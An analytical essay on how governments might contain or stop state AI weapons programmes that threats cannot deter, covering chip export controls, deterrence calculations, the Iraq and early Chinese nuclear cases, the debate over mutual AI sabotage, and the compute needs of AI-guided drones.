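# Containing state AI weapons programmes that cannot be deterred: export controls, verification and force

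## The problem: limiting a programme that threats do not stop

A government that wants to keep another state from building a weapon usually begins with threats. If the threats fail, it can try to limit what the other state can build, or try to end the programme. Governments have faced this choice many times over nuclear and chemical weapons. They now face it over artificial intelligence (AI) too, because armed forces use AI and the most capable systems run on specialised chips that only a few companies can make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known statement of the idea. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

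### Deterrence and what comes after it

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from doing something by changing what it expects to happen if it does. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) adopts the economist Thomas Schelling's formulation, in which deterrence combines credible threats with assurances. The most common form is deterrence by punishment, which threatens a loss greater than the gain the opponent hopes for. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, and Defense Priorities (2025), a US foreign-policy think tank, attributes this largely to the nuclear threat that each could make against the others.

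According to Lonergan, a threat of this kind works only if the opponent understands it, believes it, values what it puts at risk, and trusts that complying will avert the punishment. A state that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back. A state is undeterrable with respect to a given act when no threat that others can credibly make would keep it from that act. The same government might accept years of sanctions for the sake of a weapons programme and still be afraid to attack a nuclear-armed neighbour. The US government has changed its view of how common such cases are. RAND's *Deterrence* (2008) recounts that the 2002 national security strategy declared deterrence irrelevant to most future challenges, and that the 2006 edition retracted the claim.

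Containment limits what a hostile programme can achieve, or how far its owner can use it, without ending the programme. The name recalls the Cold War, when the United States and its allies left the Soviet arsenal in place but constrained it with alliances, arms-control treaties and export controls. In the opinion essay *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) credits that regime with keeping nuclear proliferation low and preventing direct war between nuclear powers. But the regime also included the American nuclear umbrella, so deterrence may deserve much of the credit.

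Eradication means ending a programme, whether by sabotage, attack, a change of regime or dismantlement that outsiders can verify. Sabotage can damage a programme without ending it. In a well-known case, the computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but in 2015, some years after the worm came to light, Iran still had enough of a nuclear programme for the Obama administration to negotiate limits on it.

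A preventive attack is one means of eradication. It aims to stop a future shift in power that the attacker fears, whereas a pre-emptive attack hits an enemy who is about to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. That would have been a preventive attack, because China did not yet have a bomb to strike with. The United States did not go through with it.

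### Using a weapon and acquiring one

A threat can aim to stop a state from acquiring a weapon or from using it, and success at one is little evidence of success at the other. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several have acquired nuclear weapons over the objections of stronger powers. Lonergan makes the same distinction for military AI and thinks that deterring particular uses in particular situations is more realistic than deterring acquisition.

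She sees several obstacles to deterring development. A state has trouble phrasing a threat against a future capability that it cannot yet describe, and it may have no reliable sign that a rival is close. If everyone expects the capability to bring an enormous advantage, there may be no available punishment that outweighs it. A state that threatens a rival over development also assumes that there is a clear line between having the capability and not having it, and that an army will adopt whatever its engineers build. She compares this with cyber operations, where the great powers have largely failed to deter the development of malicious tools in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks.

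Her one exception is that a state might credibly threaten the things AI development depends on: the electricity supply, data centres and access to advanced chips. A state that has given up on threats can still withhold or destroy these things without changing the other government's mind.

### What counts as a state AI weapons programme

AI is not a weapon in itself. Lonergan, following the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares it to electricity, a general-purpose technology that improves other things. A "state AI weapons programme" can therefore mean at least three different kinds of project, and one state may pursue all of them.

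One is AI on board weapons, meaning software inside a drone, missile or boat that steers it, recognises a target and closes in, even when jamming has cut the link to a human operator. This software needs little computing power. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly a fourteenth as powerful as the company's H200 data-centre chip. The paper also cites Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

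Another is AI for intelligence, targeting and command. This software processes more images, intercepts and reports than human analysts could, and proposes targets or courses of action. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, gives several examples. The US Defense Department's Project Maven, begun in 2017, applied image-recognition networks to surveillance data. Ukraine used MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence during the recapture of Kherson. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems use satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage to find targets.

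The last is the frontier general model, one of the most capable of its time, which a state wants for cyber operations, weapons research or strategic dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine such systems disabling a country's infrastructure without warning or revealing the positions of nuclear submarines. A state that could locate those submarines might escape nuclear retaliation altogether. These are conjectures about what a future model might do. Documented military uses are more modest. For example, the Belfer Center reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations.

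That example also shows that it can be hard to tell what belongs to a state's "programme". DeepSeek is a private firm with mostly civilian users, and it publishes its models' parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The Belfer Center adds that smaller states can license models from leading American companies, several of which have dropped bans on military use. A state's armed forces can therefore use frontier AI that the state did not train.

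Gupta and Reddie instead define the danger by its effect. They consider AI weaponised when someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or when a system has the immediate capability to do so, whatever its developer intended. This definition usefully covers a civilian model that can find unknown software flaws, but it is too wide for containment, because a capable enough chatbot would count as a weapon in every country that hosts one. Containment concerns a state's effort to obtain AI for military ends and the inputs that effort needs.

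### Chips, training and running

Compute, the processing power used for AI, is the input that outsiders can most easily influence. It comes mainly from specialised chips, most of them descended from graphics processors, that carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Engineers count these operations in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.

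Large modern AI models need computing power at two stages, training and inference (Del Sozzo et al., 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In training, the developer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the errors and slightly adjusts the parameters. For the largest models, this occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. The result is a file of numbers, the model's weights. Inference means running the model by applying those finished weights to a new question or image. A single answer takes very little compute, but thousands of copies working around the clock need a great many chips. A state short of chips will therefore have weaker models and run fewer copies of them. If it obtains finished weights from elsewhere, it needs chips only to run the model.

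Chips are easier to control than code, mostly because they are physical objects. Manufacturers have to make them in extremely complex plants and ship them. Officials can count them, set a performance limit, require a licence and inspect the building where they are supposed to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, bases its monitoring scheme largely on the present complexity and centralisation of chipmaking. A new way of making chips outside the known plants would weaken any such scheme.

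A file of weights has none of these properties. A thief can copy it without removing the original, and nobody can recall it after publication. Governments have nonetheless tried to control weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) traces how US export law moved from chips to models. A January 2025 framework covered the weights of the most advanced closed models for the first time, but within four months the next administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. In 2026 a government letter required a licence for any transfer of two model families, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person anywhere. Such a rule binds the company that holds the file but has no effect on copies that are already public.

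Chips are still hard to control. Export controls work as intended only if someone can check who uses the chips after the sale, notice when a buyer diverts them through a third country, and stop the target from renting the same computing power online. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide none of these abilities.

Gupta and Reddie make a more basic objection. They argue that US officials correctly saw compute as a bottleneck for frontier research, but then wrongly treated it as a measure of the danger of weaponisation and regulated it because they could count it. The objection is persuasive for drone software, which runs on cheap and common hardware. It is much less so for a state that wants to train its own frontier models, although Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese firms have trained strong models on chips that complied with the export rules.

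### Limiting intent and limiting capability

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence to restrain superpowers, but not "rogue actors", which it defines as terrorist groups and "small pariah states". The paper argues that superpowers can sabotage one another's AI projects, and that fear of sabotage should keep each of them from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), though critics dispute that it would work. Because rogue actors are less predictable, the paper proposes limiting their capabilities, by keeping chips and dangerous models out of their hands, rather than relying on threats.

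The argument for starting with chips is that AI capability depends on compute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. Compute comes from physical chips, which states can track much as they track enriched uranium, so keeping chips from a state would also keep it from getting the capability. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose protecting model weights against theft and putting safeguards on the models that companies offer to the public. They present these measures together as a way to gain time for societies to make themselves harder to hurt.

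Two steps in this argument deserve caution. The correlation concerns general models on general tests, so it supports the case for denying frontier models but is little evidence about the software in a drone. "Less predictable" is also a weaker claim than "undeterrable". A pariah state, unlike a terrorist group that may have no territory to threaten, has a capital, an army and rulers who want to survive, so grouping the two does not show that threats would fail against any particular government.

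The largest real effort at denial, the US chip controls of October 2022, also had a different target, since it aimed to slow China's military modernisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who saw the controls and their 2023 successors as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" covering the most advanced AI chips. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues treat China as a rival superpower to be deterred, and even as a possible partner that might guard its own chips against smugglers. They are not wholly consistent, since their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes chips to China. American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration authorised sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

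The mismatch affects what anyone can learn from the Chinese case. China is rich, trades with everyone and has its own chip industry. A small pariah state would have far less to fall back on, which should make denial more effective. But it would also need far fewer chips, so an amount of smuggled hardware too small to matter to China might be enough. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### What stands in for a precedent

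No outsiders are known to have contained or eradicated a state's AI weapons programme after threats had failed. The chip controls on China are the closest test, but many analysts think China can be deterred. Older evidence comes from earlier restrictions on computer sales and from the export controls, inspections, sabotage and bombing that states have used against nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Beyond that, there are only estimates and untried proposals.

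How far the older cases apply to AI is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium because both are hard to produce and having more of either yields more capability. Ferguson argues that nuclear weapons require distinctive facilities, while the components of AI weapons (drone designs, explosives, processors, freely available models) are already widespread, fairly easy to hide and unlikely ever to come under full control. Much of this disagreement arises because they have different programmes in mind. Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, takes a large plant, a lot of electricity and equipment from a handful of suppliers, whereas putting a small model on a drone takes none of these. Even for frontier models the comparison is imperfect, because a state that steals a model's weights can make as many copies as it has chips to run, while one that steals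 enriched uranium gets only the quantity it takes.

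## How to judge that a state cannot be deterred

Before a government replaces threats with containment or force, it should have grounds for thinking that threats would fail. A rival's hostility or cruelty is not sufficient grounds, because many hostile and cruel governments have backed down when the danger was clear. A short calculation is more useful, because anyone who calls a state undeterrable then has to name the quantity that makes it so. No government is known to have made this judgement about an AI weapons programme, so the evidence comes from Iraq, China's first bomb and arguments about an untried proposal.

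### When a threat should work

Suppose a state is deciding whether to build a weapon. Let G be its gain if it finishes, p the chance that others detect the programme and punish it first, and L the loss they would then impose. Assume also that the punishment ends the programme, so a state that others catch never collects G. Going ahead is then worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and holding back is worth zero. The state should hold back when

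pL > (1 − p)G

If G is 100 and p is 0.2, the expected gain is 80, and L must exceed 400 to outweigh it. If p rises to 0.6, the expected gain falls to 40 and L only has to exceed about 67. Tripling the chance of punishment cuts the necessary punishment to a sixth, because a higher p makes the loss more likely and the prize less likely. A government that wants its threats to work may therefore gain more by improving its intelligence than by threatening heavier punishment.

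All three quantities are the target's own estimates. A ruler who puts p at 0.1 will ignore any threatened loss below 900, even if the true chance of punishment is 0.9. The political scientist Karl Mueller applies this point to AI in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that leaders will act on what they believe about the technology, so a mistaken fear that a rival is about to win could still start a war.

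The test also assumes that leaders weigh average outcomes, which real leaders may not do. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a cautious leadership might drop a project that looks worthwhile on average if the chance of losing the whole investment is high enough. Fear or ambition could lead another leadership to pursue a project that does not look worthwhile on average.

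### Why threats fail

A ruler with unusual aims might want revenge or regional dominance so badly that G is enormous, or he might not care about what others threaten to destroy. If G is 2,000 instead of 100, then even at p = 0.6 the threatened loss has to exceed 1,333. But rulers who are indifferent to one kind of loss are seldom indifferent to all of them. A dictator who doesn't care about sanctions on his population may care a great deal about his own life and his control of the army, and a threat to those has a different L.

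Suppose a state fears for its survival and expects to lose S if it ends up without the weapon, whether it holds back or is stopped. Deterrence then requires pL > (1 − p)(G + S), so S has the same effect as extra gain. With p at 0.6, raising S from 0 to 400 raises the necessary punishment from 67 to 333. An ordinary, prudent government can therefore be very hard to deter, and threats can make matters worse if they convince it that it needs the weapon.

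The same government may also doubt that complying would protect it from punishment. If it sees a chance q of suffering L even after giving up the programme, only the difference between p and q gives it a reason to comply, and the condition becomes (p − q)L > (1 − p)G. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, L must exceed 133. If q is as high as p, no punishment is large enough. This is why Schelling paired threats with assurances, and why a government that demands disarmament while openly planning to overthrow the regime weakens its own threat.

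Poor detection and disbelief that the punisher will act both lower p, which is roughly the chance of timely detection multiplied by the chance that the punisher then acts. If the chance of detection is 60% and the chance of action is one in three, p is 0.2, and the loss needed to deter the state rises from 67 back to 400. In either case, outsiders see the state continue building, but the remedies have little in common. Better intelligence can help find a hidden plant, but it doesn't fix a reputation for bluffing, which requires a show of resolve.

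Finally, some programmes would remove others' power to punish them if they succeeded, so the punishment must come before then. If others have a 20% chance each year of catching and punishing a programme that takes three years, p is about 0.49 and L must exceed 105 to deter it. If the work takes one year, p is 0.2 and L must exceed 400. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could block the attack. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI would protect a state that well. He expects nuclear powers to stay vulnerable to one another, because a defender can use decoys, keep its systems off networks and change how it delivers its weapons, and because an attacker could never rehearse the disarming strike. If he is right, the need to punish before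 the programme succeeds is a serious problem for states without nuclear weapons and a smaller one for states that have them.

### The argument over Iraq

The best-documented attempt to call a state undeterrable preceded the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of the White House's 2002 National Security Strategy, made the general case. It describes "rogue states" that brutalise their own people, break treaties, sponsor terrorism, hate the United States and are determined to get weapons of mass destruction. According to the chapter, the Soviet Union had been cautious and broadly content with the existing order, whereas rogue leaders gamble with their people's lives, regard such weapons as "weapons of choice" and might use them to keep the United States from defending their neighbours.

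The wording on deterrence is more careful than the policy based on it. The White House says threats of retaliation are "less likely to work" against rogue leaders, and it rules out traditional deterrence only for terrorists. Record (2003), a former Senate Armed Services Committee staff member, also reads the doctrine as making this distinction. Yet the chapter also lists an "inability to deter a potential attacker" among the reasons for striking first. Much of its description of rogue states is irrelevant, because brutality at home and contempt for treaties are reasons to distrust a government's word but reveal little about its p or L.

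In *Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred* (2002), Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, accepted that Saddam Hussein did not want to die but argued that he was "unintentionally suicidal", a gambler who knew little of the outside world and whose advisers told him what he wanted to hear. The Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov, who went to Baghdad in 1991 to urge a withdrawal from Kuwait, came away thinking that Saddam might not have complete information, because people who brought him bad news could be severely punished. In terms of the test, Pollack was saying that Saddam's estimate of p was far too low and that nobody could correct it.

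He backed this with a series of Saddam's misjudgements. In 1974 Saddam attacked the Kurds, assuming that Iran would not help them. Iran sent in troops, and to avoid an invasion Saddam signed an accord that gave Iran everything it wanted. In 1980 he attacked Iran, expecting the new Islamic Republic to collapse, and nearly lost his regime in the war. In 1991 he stayed in Kuwait because he believed that the American-led coalition would not attack, or would lose if it did.

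Pollack also addressed the best evidence that Saddam could be deterred, which was that Iraq had not used chemical or biological weapons in the 1991 war. Secretary of State James Baker had delivered a letter threatening the "severest consequences" if Iraq used such weapons, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields or carried out terrorism against the United States. Saddam destroyed the oil fields and sent out hit squads anyway. Pollack thought that fear of Israeli nuclear retaliation might explain why no chemical warheads hit Israel, but Iraqi engineers also knew that the warheads were bad. After the war, inspectors and defectors revealed a secret missile unit with orders to fire chemical and biological warheads at Israel if the coalition marched on Baghdad or Iraq came under nuclear attack. A secret order cannot deter anyone, so Pollack concluded that the unit existed for revenge. He added that, according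 to defectors, Saddam thought his greatest mistake was invading Kuwait before he had a nuclear weapon. Pollack saw a choice between war with Iraq now and war after it had acquired nuclear weapons.

In *An Unnecessary War* (2003), the international-relations scholars John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt argue instead that Saddam Hussein could be deterred. Both are realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and security. In the version published in the British magazine Prospect, they cite Saddam's past dealings as evidence that he was "eminently deterrable". They go further in the version published by the Belfer Center, arguing that the United States could contain even a nuclear-armed Iraq, as it had contained the Soviet Union. Morgan (2002), in *Deterrence and the Contemporary Situation in the Middle East*, had also judged Saddam "not beyond deterring".

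Much of Pollack's own evidence fits their view. Saddam gave way to Iran in the 1970s once an invasion looked likely, as a deterrable ruler would. The United States had not clearly threatened him before he invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and its ambassador had told him a week earlier that Washington had no opinion on Arab border disputes. His refusal to leave Kuwait in January 1991 is much harder to reconcile with their view, because by then he faced an explicit deadline and a large army. The record suggests that Saddam responded to threats when he understood them, but often understood them late. That is a reason to make threats blunter and deliver them in person, but it does not show that no threat would work.

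Inspectors settled part of the argument after the invasion. Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that Charles Duelfer, who led the final stage of the search for weapons, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and eliminated its nuclear programme after the 1991 war. The Los Angeles Times (2004) quotes his finding that Iraq's ability to restart the nuclear programme had "progressively decayed", and his predecessor David Kay's conclusion that "we were almost all wrong". On the eve of the war, Pollack's *A Last Chance to Stop Iraq* (2003) had warned that outsiders had a very poor record of predicting Iraq's nuclear progress. They were wrong again, this time because they overestimated it.

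Saddam still valued the weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* reports that he and his generals believed that chemical strikes had ended the war with Iran, and that his order to disperse such weapons, with permission to use them, had saved Baghdad in 1991. Investigators also concluded that he wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. So G was high, yet he went without the weapons for twelve years. Fear of punishment, a lack of means under sanctions and inspections, or both may explain this. No one can say whether a nuclear-armed Saddam would have been cautious, since he never had the bomb. But the findings do undermine the claim that he would pursue weapons whatever the risk.

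### China before and after its first bomb

American officials had similar fears about Mao Zedong. In 1957 Mao told communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the other half would survive and imperialism would be gone. This suggested that he put a very low value on L. The Kennedy administration worried that a bomb would embolden him across Asia, and in 1963 it sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, without success. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

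China's decision to keep building the bomb despite the opposition of both superpowers may not show that it was impossible to deter. Washington discussed an attack in private but never gave Beijing a clear ultimatum, so Chinese leaders may have thought p was small. The survival term was also large. The United States had hinted at nuclear strikes on China during the Korean War and again in the Taiwan crises, and Mao decided to build a bomb during the first of those crises, in early 1955. American threats were probably one of his main reasons.

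But China has never used the weapon, and on the day of the test it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. It kept its arsenal small for decades, although it has expanded it quickly in recent years. When fighting broke out on the Soviet border in 1969 and Moscow hinted at strikes on Chinese nuclear sites, Beijing agreed to talks. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, had predicted before the test that China would be cautious because the American arsenal was so much larger. The balance of forces predicted China's behaviour better than Mao's statements about nuclear war did.

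This is a single case, and a different leader might have behaved differently. China's bomb also created dangers besides the risk of its use, including China's later help to Pakistan's nuclear programme. Still, officials in 1964 had about as much reason to call Mao undeterrable as officials in 2002 had with Saddam, and an attack on that basis would have risked a major war to prevent a nuclear attack that did not happen.

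### Can threats stop a bid for AI dominance?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is a claim about deterring states from acquiring a capability, which is harder than deterring them from using it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state that fears domination by a rival's superintelligence will first covertly interfere with the rival's training runs and then, if necessary, attack its data centres. The clearest trigger they identify is an "intelligence recursion", fully automated AI research in which AI systems design their successors.

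Sabotage takes away the programme and imposes little other loss, so L is close to zero and the left-hand side of the inequality nearly vanishes. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made the same objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state that halts its programme loses about what it would lose to an attack, so it might as well try. But trying takes money and effort, K, so the state holds back when pL + K > (1 − p)G. With G at 100, K at 10 and no further punishment, p has to exceed 0.9. Sabotage alone therefore deters only if it is almost sure to succeed or if the attempt takes a great deal of money and effort.

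MIRI doubts that sabotage is anywhere near that reliable. Developers save copies of a model as they train it and can go back to the last good one. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay describes a small sample of war games in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other and both kept going at a slower pace. A defender could raise L by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but that would escalate limited sabotage into the kind of threat that starts wars.

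The judgement also depends on seeing the programme. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and is far harder to spot. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, surprised senior officials in two American administrations. Observers could just as easily take a stockpile of chips bought for a national cloud service as evidence of a race for superintelligence.

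Critics also say there is no clear line to cross. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. An AI developer can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI adds that waiting until AI systems do the research unaided means reacting as late as possible. It also says the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

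The threats of sabotage may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so the risk of nuclear war could deter China from attacking an American data centre. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

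All of this assumes that each side expects to lose everything if the other wins, which is also in doubt. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and that it could probably steal a finished model. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use counts as much as having the best model. Leaders who don't expect to be defeated have little reason to risk a war to prevent it. That could change if they came to believe in a sudden breakthrough.

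Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* tries to quantify the dispute, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. It gives a 70% chance that China expects near-total loss of power if America alone gets superintelligence, a 60% chance that China then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that America backs down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the result to 15%, while raising each by ten would increase it to 39%.

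Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this criticism is about the AI race itself. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would frighten states even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that an agreed sequence of warnings and limited attacks is safer than improvising. They think most critics ask for too much precision. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that sabotage need not be traceable, since the fear of losing a project can deter a state no matter who would carry out the sabotage.

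Their most interesting answer is to the objection about costs. They argue that even a state determined to build superintelligence would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which slows the research, and that it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. This raises K and lowers G in the notation above. If the state ignored every warning, others would at least have confirmation of its "belligerent intentions".

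The claim about slowing the research is plausible, but a scheme that delays a determined rival without stopping it is containment, and has to be judged by how long the delay lasts. The claim about intentions is weaker, because hardening is not evidence of what a state intends. A state that fears an attack and a state that plans to dominate the world will both bury and guard their data centres. The comparison with the power grid is also imperfect, because a blackout is a distinct event with obvious victims, unlike progress in AI research.

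Other researchers would rather reduce the fear that drives the race. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and invest in surviving whatever the other side builds. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI sector more resilient. In the test's terms, both plans lower S. None of these writers is mainly concerned with a small pariah state. Such a state would have fewer data centres to defend and less ability to retaliate, so threats against it should be more credible, but its rulers might fear for their survival much more.

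### Criteria and evidence

A government can conclude that deterrence has failed only if it clearly made a threat. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target must be unable to reach its goal without the forbidden act, and the threatener must be able to monitor for that act and explain what is forbidden. The threatener must also have a credible ability and a credible will to carry out the threat. The penalty must outweigh the target's gain, and the target must respond to penalties at all. If a government has not met the conditions within its control, it has learned little about the other side. Once it has met them, it can look for the particular cause of failure.

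| Reason threats might fail | Evidence needed | What to try before giving up on threats |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual aims | Records of private deliberations; choices the ruler made when the danger was plain | Threaten something the ruler values more |
| Survival stakes | Signs that the ruler expects to fall without the weapon, or to face attack even after giving it up | Offer guarantees, and stop calling for a change of regime |
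| Poor detection | The watchers' own record of finding programmes in time, including false alarms | More intelligence, or inspections |
| Disbelief | Earlier threats carried out or dropped; who briefs the ruler and what they dare to tell him | Direct messages and limited demonstrations of resolve |
| Success would end the power to punish | A technical estimate of what the finished weapon could do, and of which forces would survive it | Protect the means of retaliation, or set an earlier line |

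Private deliberations are the best of these kinds of evidence, though outsiders usually learn of them too late, as they did in Iraq. Past behaviour under a clear threat is the next best. Public rhetoric, such as Mao's, is poor evidence because leaders have reasons to sound fearless. A history of miscalculation can support the judgement that a state cannot be deterred, but only together with evidence, like Primakov's, that accurate warnings do not reach the person who decides.

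The judgement should also name the act to be deterred and the threats considered. Intelligence officers can investigate whether any sanction or air strike that its opponents could credibly threaten would deter a state from training a frontier model. If they are asked only whether the state is "undeterrable", they may describe the ruler's character instead. A state may well meet the criteria for being undeterrable from acquiring a weapon but not from using it. Its opponents can then try to slow the programme and still rely on threats to prevent the weapon's use.

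### The cost of being wrong

Few governments will ever be certain that a state cannot be deterred, so they need a way to act on a probability. Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a state is undeterrable. If it is, its weapon will do 1,000 units of harm, and if it is not, threats will prevent that harm. Suppose also that an attack would halve the risk of that harm. The expected benefit of attacking is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50 units, which officials should weigh against the harm the attack would cause through deaths, retaliation and lost alliances. If the attack would cause 30 units of harm, it is worth making. If it would cause 200, the chance that the state is undeterrable would have to be 40% for the expected benefit to equal the attack's harm.

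The 10% usually comes from multiplying separate probabilities, such as a 50% chance that a programme exists and a 20% chance that its owner cannot be deterred. Before the invasion of Iraq, the public argument was largely about Saddam's character, but the larger error was about whether he had any weapons.

On these numbers, nine attacks in ten would hit a state that threats would have restrained. After being attacked, that state may decide that only the weapon can protect it. If the attack gives a previously deterrable state even a 5% chance of becoming undeterrable, it adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 to the expected harm. This cancels nearly all of the benefit of 50, even without counting casualties.

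Officials should compare the attack with other options as well as with doing nothing. Denying the state key inputs might cut the risk by only 30%, for a benefit of 30, but if it costs 10, the net gain is 20, compared with 10 for an attack that costs 40. If the attack costs 100, it is not worth making when the chance that the state cannot be deterred is 10%. Intelligence that established whether the state could be deterred would let officials attack only if it could not. That would gain 400 one time in ten, so the intelligence would be worth up to 40.

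The opposite error, relying on threats against a state that cannot be deterred, can be worse. The government then suffers the full harm of 1,000, and it gets no second chance if the finished weapon removes its power to punish. The White House argued in 2002 that a greater threat makes inaction riskier, even when the time and place of an attack are uncertain. Writers on superintelligence use the same logic when they treat a missed warning as the end of a state's independence. If the harm is 100,000, an attack that halves the risk has an expected benefit of 500 even when there is only a 1% chance that the state is undeterrable.

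But attacking can also have a large expected harm. If the attack carries a 1% chance of a nuclear war that does the same harm of 100,000, its expected harm is at least 1,000, twice the benefit. Officials who considered bombing China in 1964 could have produced an alarming figure for either choice. When the comparison depends on small probabilities that nobody can estimate well, the time left before the programme succeeds may be a better guide. While that time is long, a government that has wrongly relied on threats can still change course, but it could not undo a mistaken attack.

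## How much compute different military AI programmes need

Withholding chips can only stop a programme that needs more of them than it can get by other means. A cruise missile needs one small chip, a headquarters can do a lot with sixteen large ones, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. These figures come mostly from arithmetic, but foreign chips that Ukrainian investigators recovered from Russian weapons, and thousands of procurement notices from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) that analysts have read, help to check them. Neither country is a clear example of a state that cannot be deterred, but Russia has been at war under heavy sanctions since 2022, so it is a reasonable test of whether outsiders can keep small chips from a determined buyer.

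### Small models on drones and missiles

A drone that picks out its own target needs a camera, an image-recognition model and a chip to run it. If the model performs 10 billion operations on each image, which is typical of a small object detector, and the camera takes 30 images a second, the chip must perform 0.3 trillion operations a second. The Jetson Orin NX, an Nvidia module smaller than a bank card, can reach 157 trillion, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile*. Real performance is well below the advertised figure, but it is still ample for a larger model or several cameras.

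Training such a model also takes little compute. Each image takes about three times as many operations in training as in use, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. A hundred passes through 100,000 images therefore take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, would need 13 minutes at 40% of its rated speed, or a few hours at the lower speeds that small models usually reach. A good gaming computer could do it in days. Collecting and labelling the images is harder. Ferguson considers China badly short of military training data because it has not fought a war since 1979.

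Russia already puts chips of this kind in its weapons. In August 2026 Ukraine's defence intelligence service reported a Jetson in the wreckage of a new air-launched cruise missile, the S-71 Monokhrom, but said only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI (ArmyInform, *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile*, 2026). HotHardware identifies it as an Orin NX packaged as recently as October 2025. The same service found a Chinese-built computer with a Jetson Orin processor in the V2U, an attack drone that Russian forces have flown near Sumy (Defence Blog, *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U's module sells for $249 (iHLS, *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*).

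Finding a chip in a wreck does not prove that it chose the target, but there is better evidence from drones that Russia apparently tested over Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators said these drones could make the final decision to strike without an operator. Earlier models had generally needed a pilot to confirm the target. The recovered Jetsons seemed to have been trained to recognise several kinds of target, including petrol stations, and on 6 July one of the drones killed three people while reportedly heading for a petrol station. All of this comes from one side in the war, although the reporters saw two of the damaged guidance systems.

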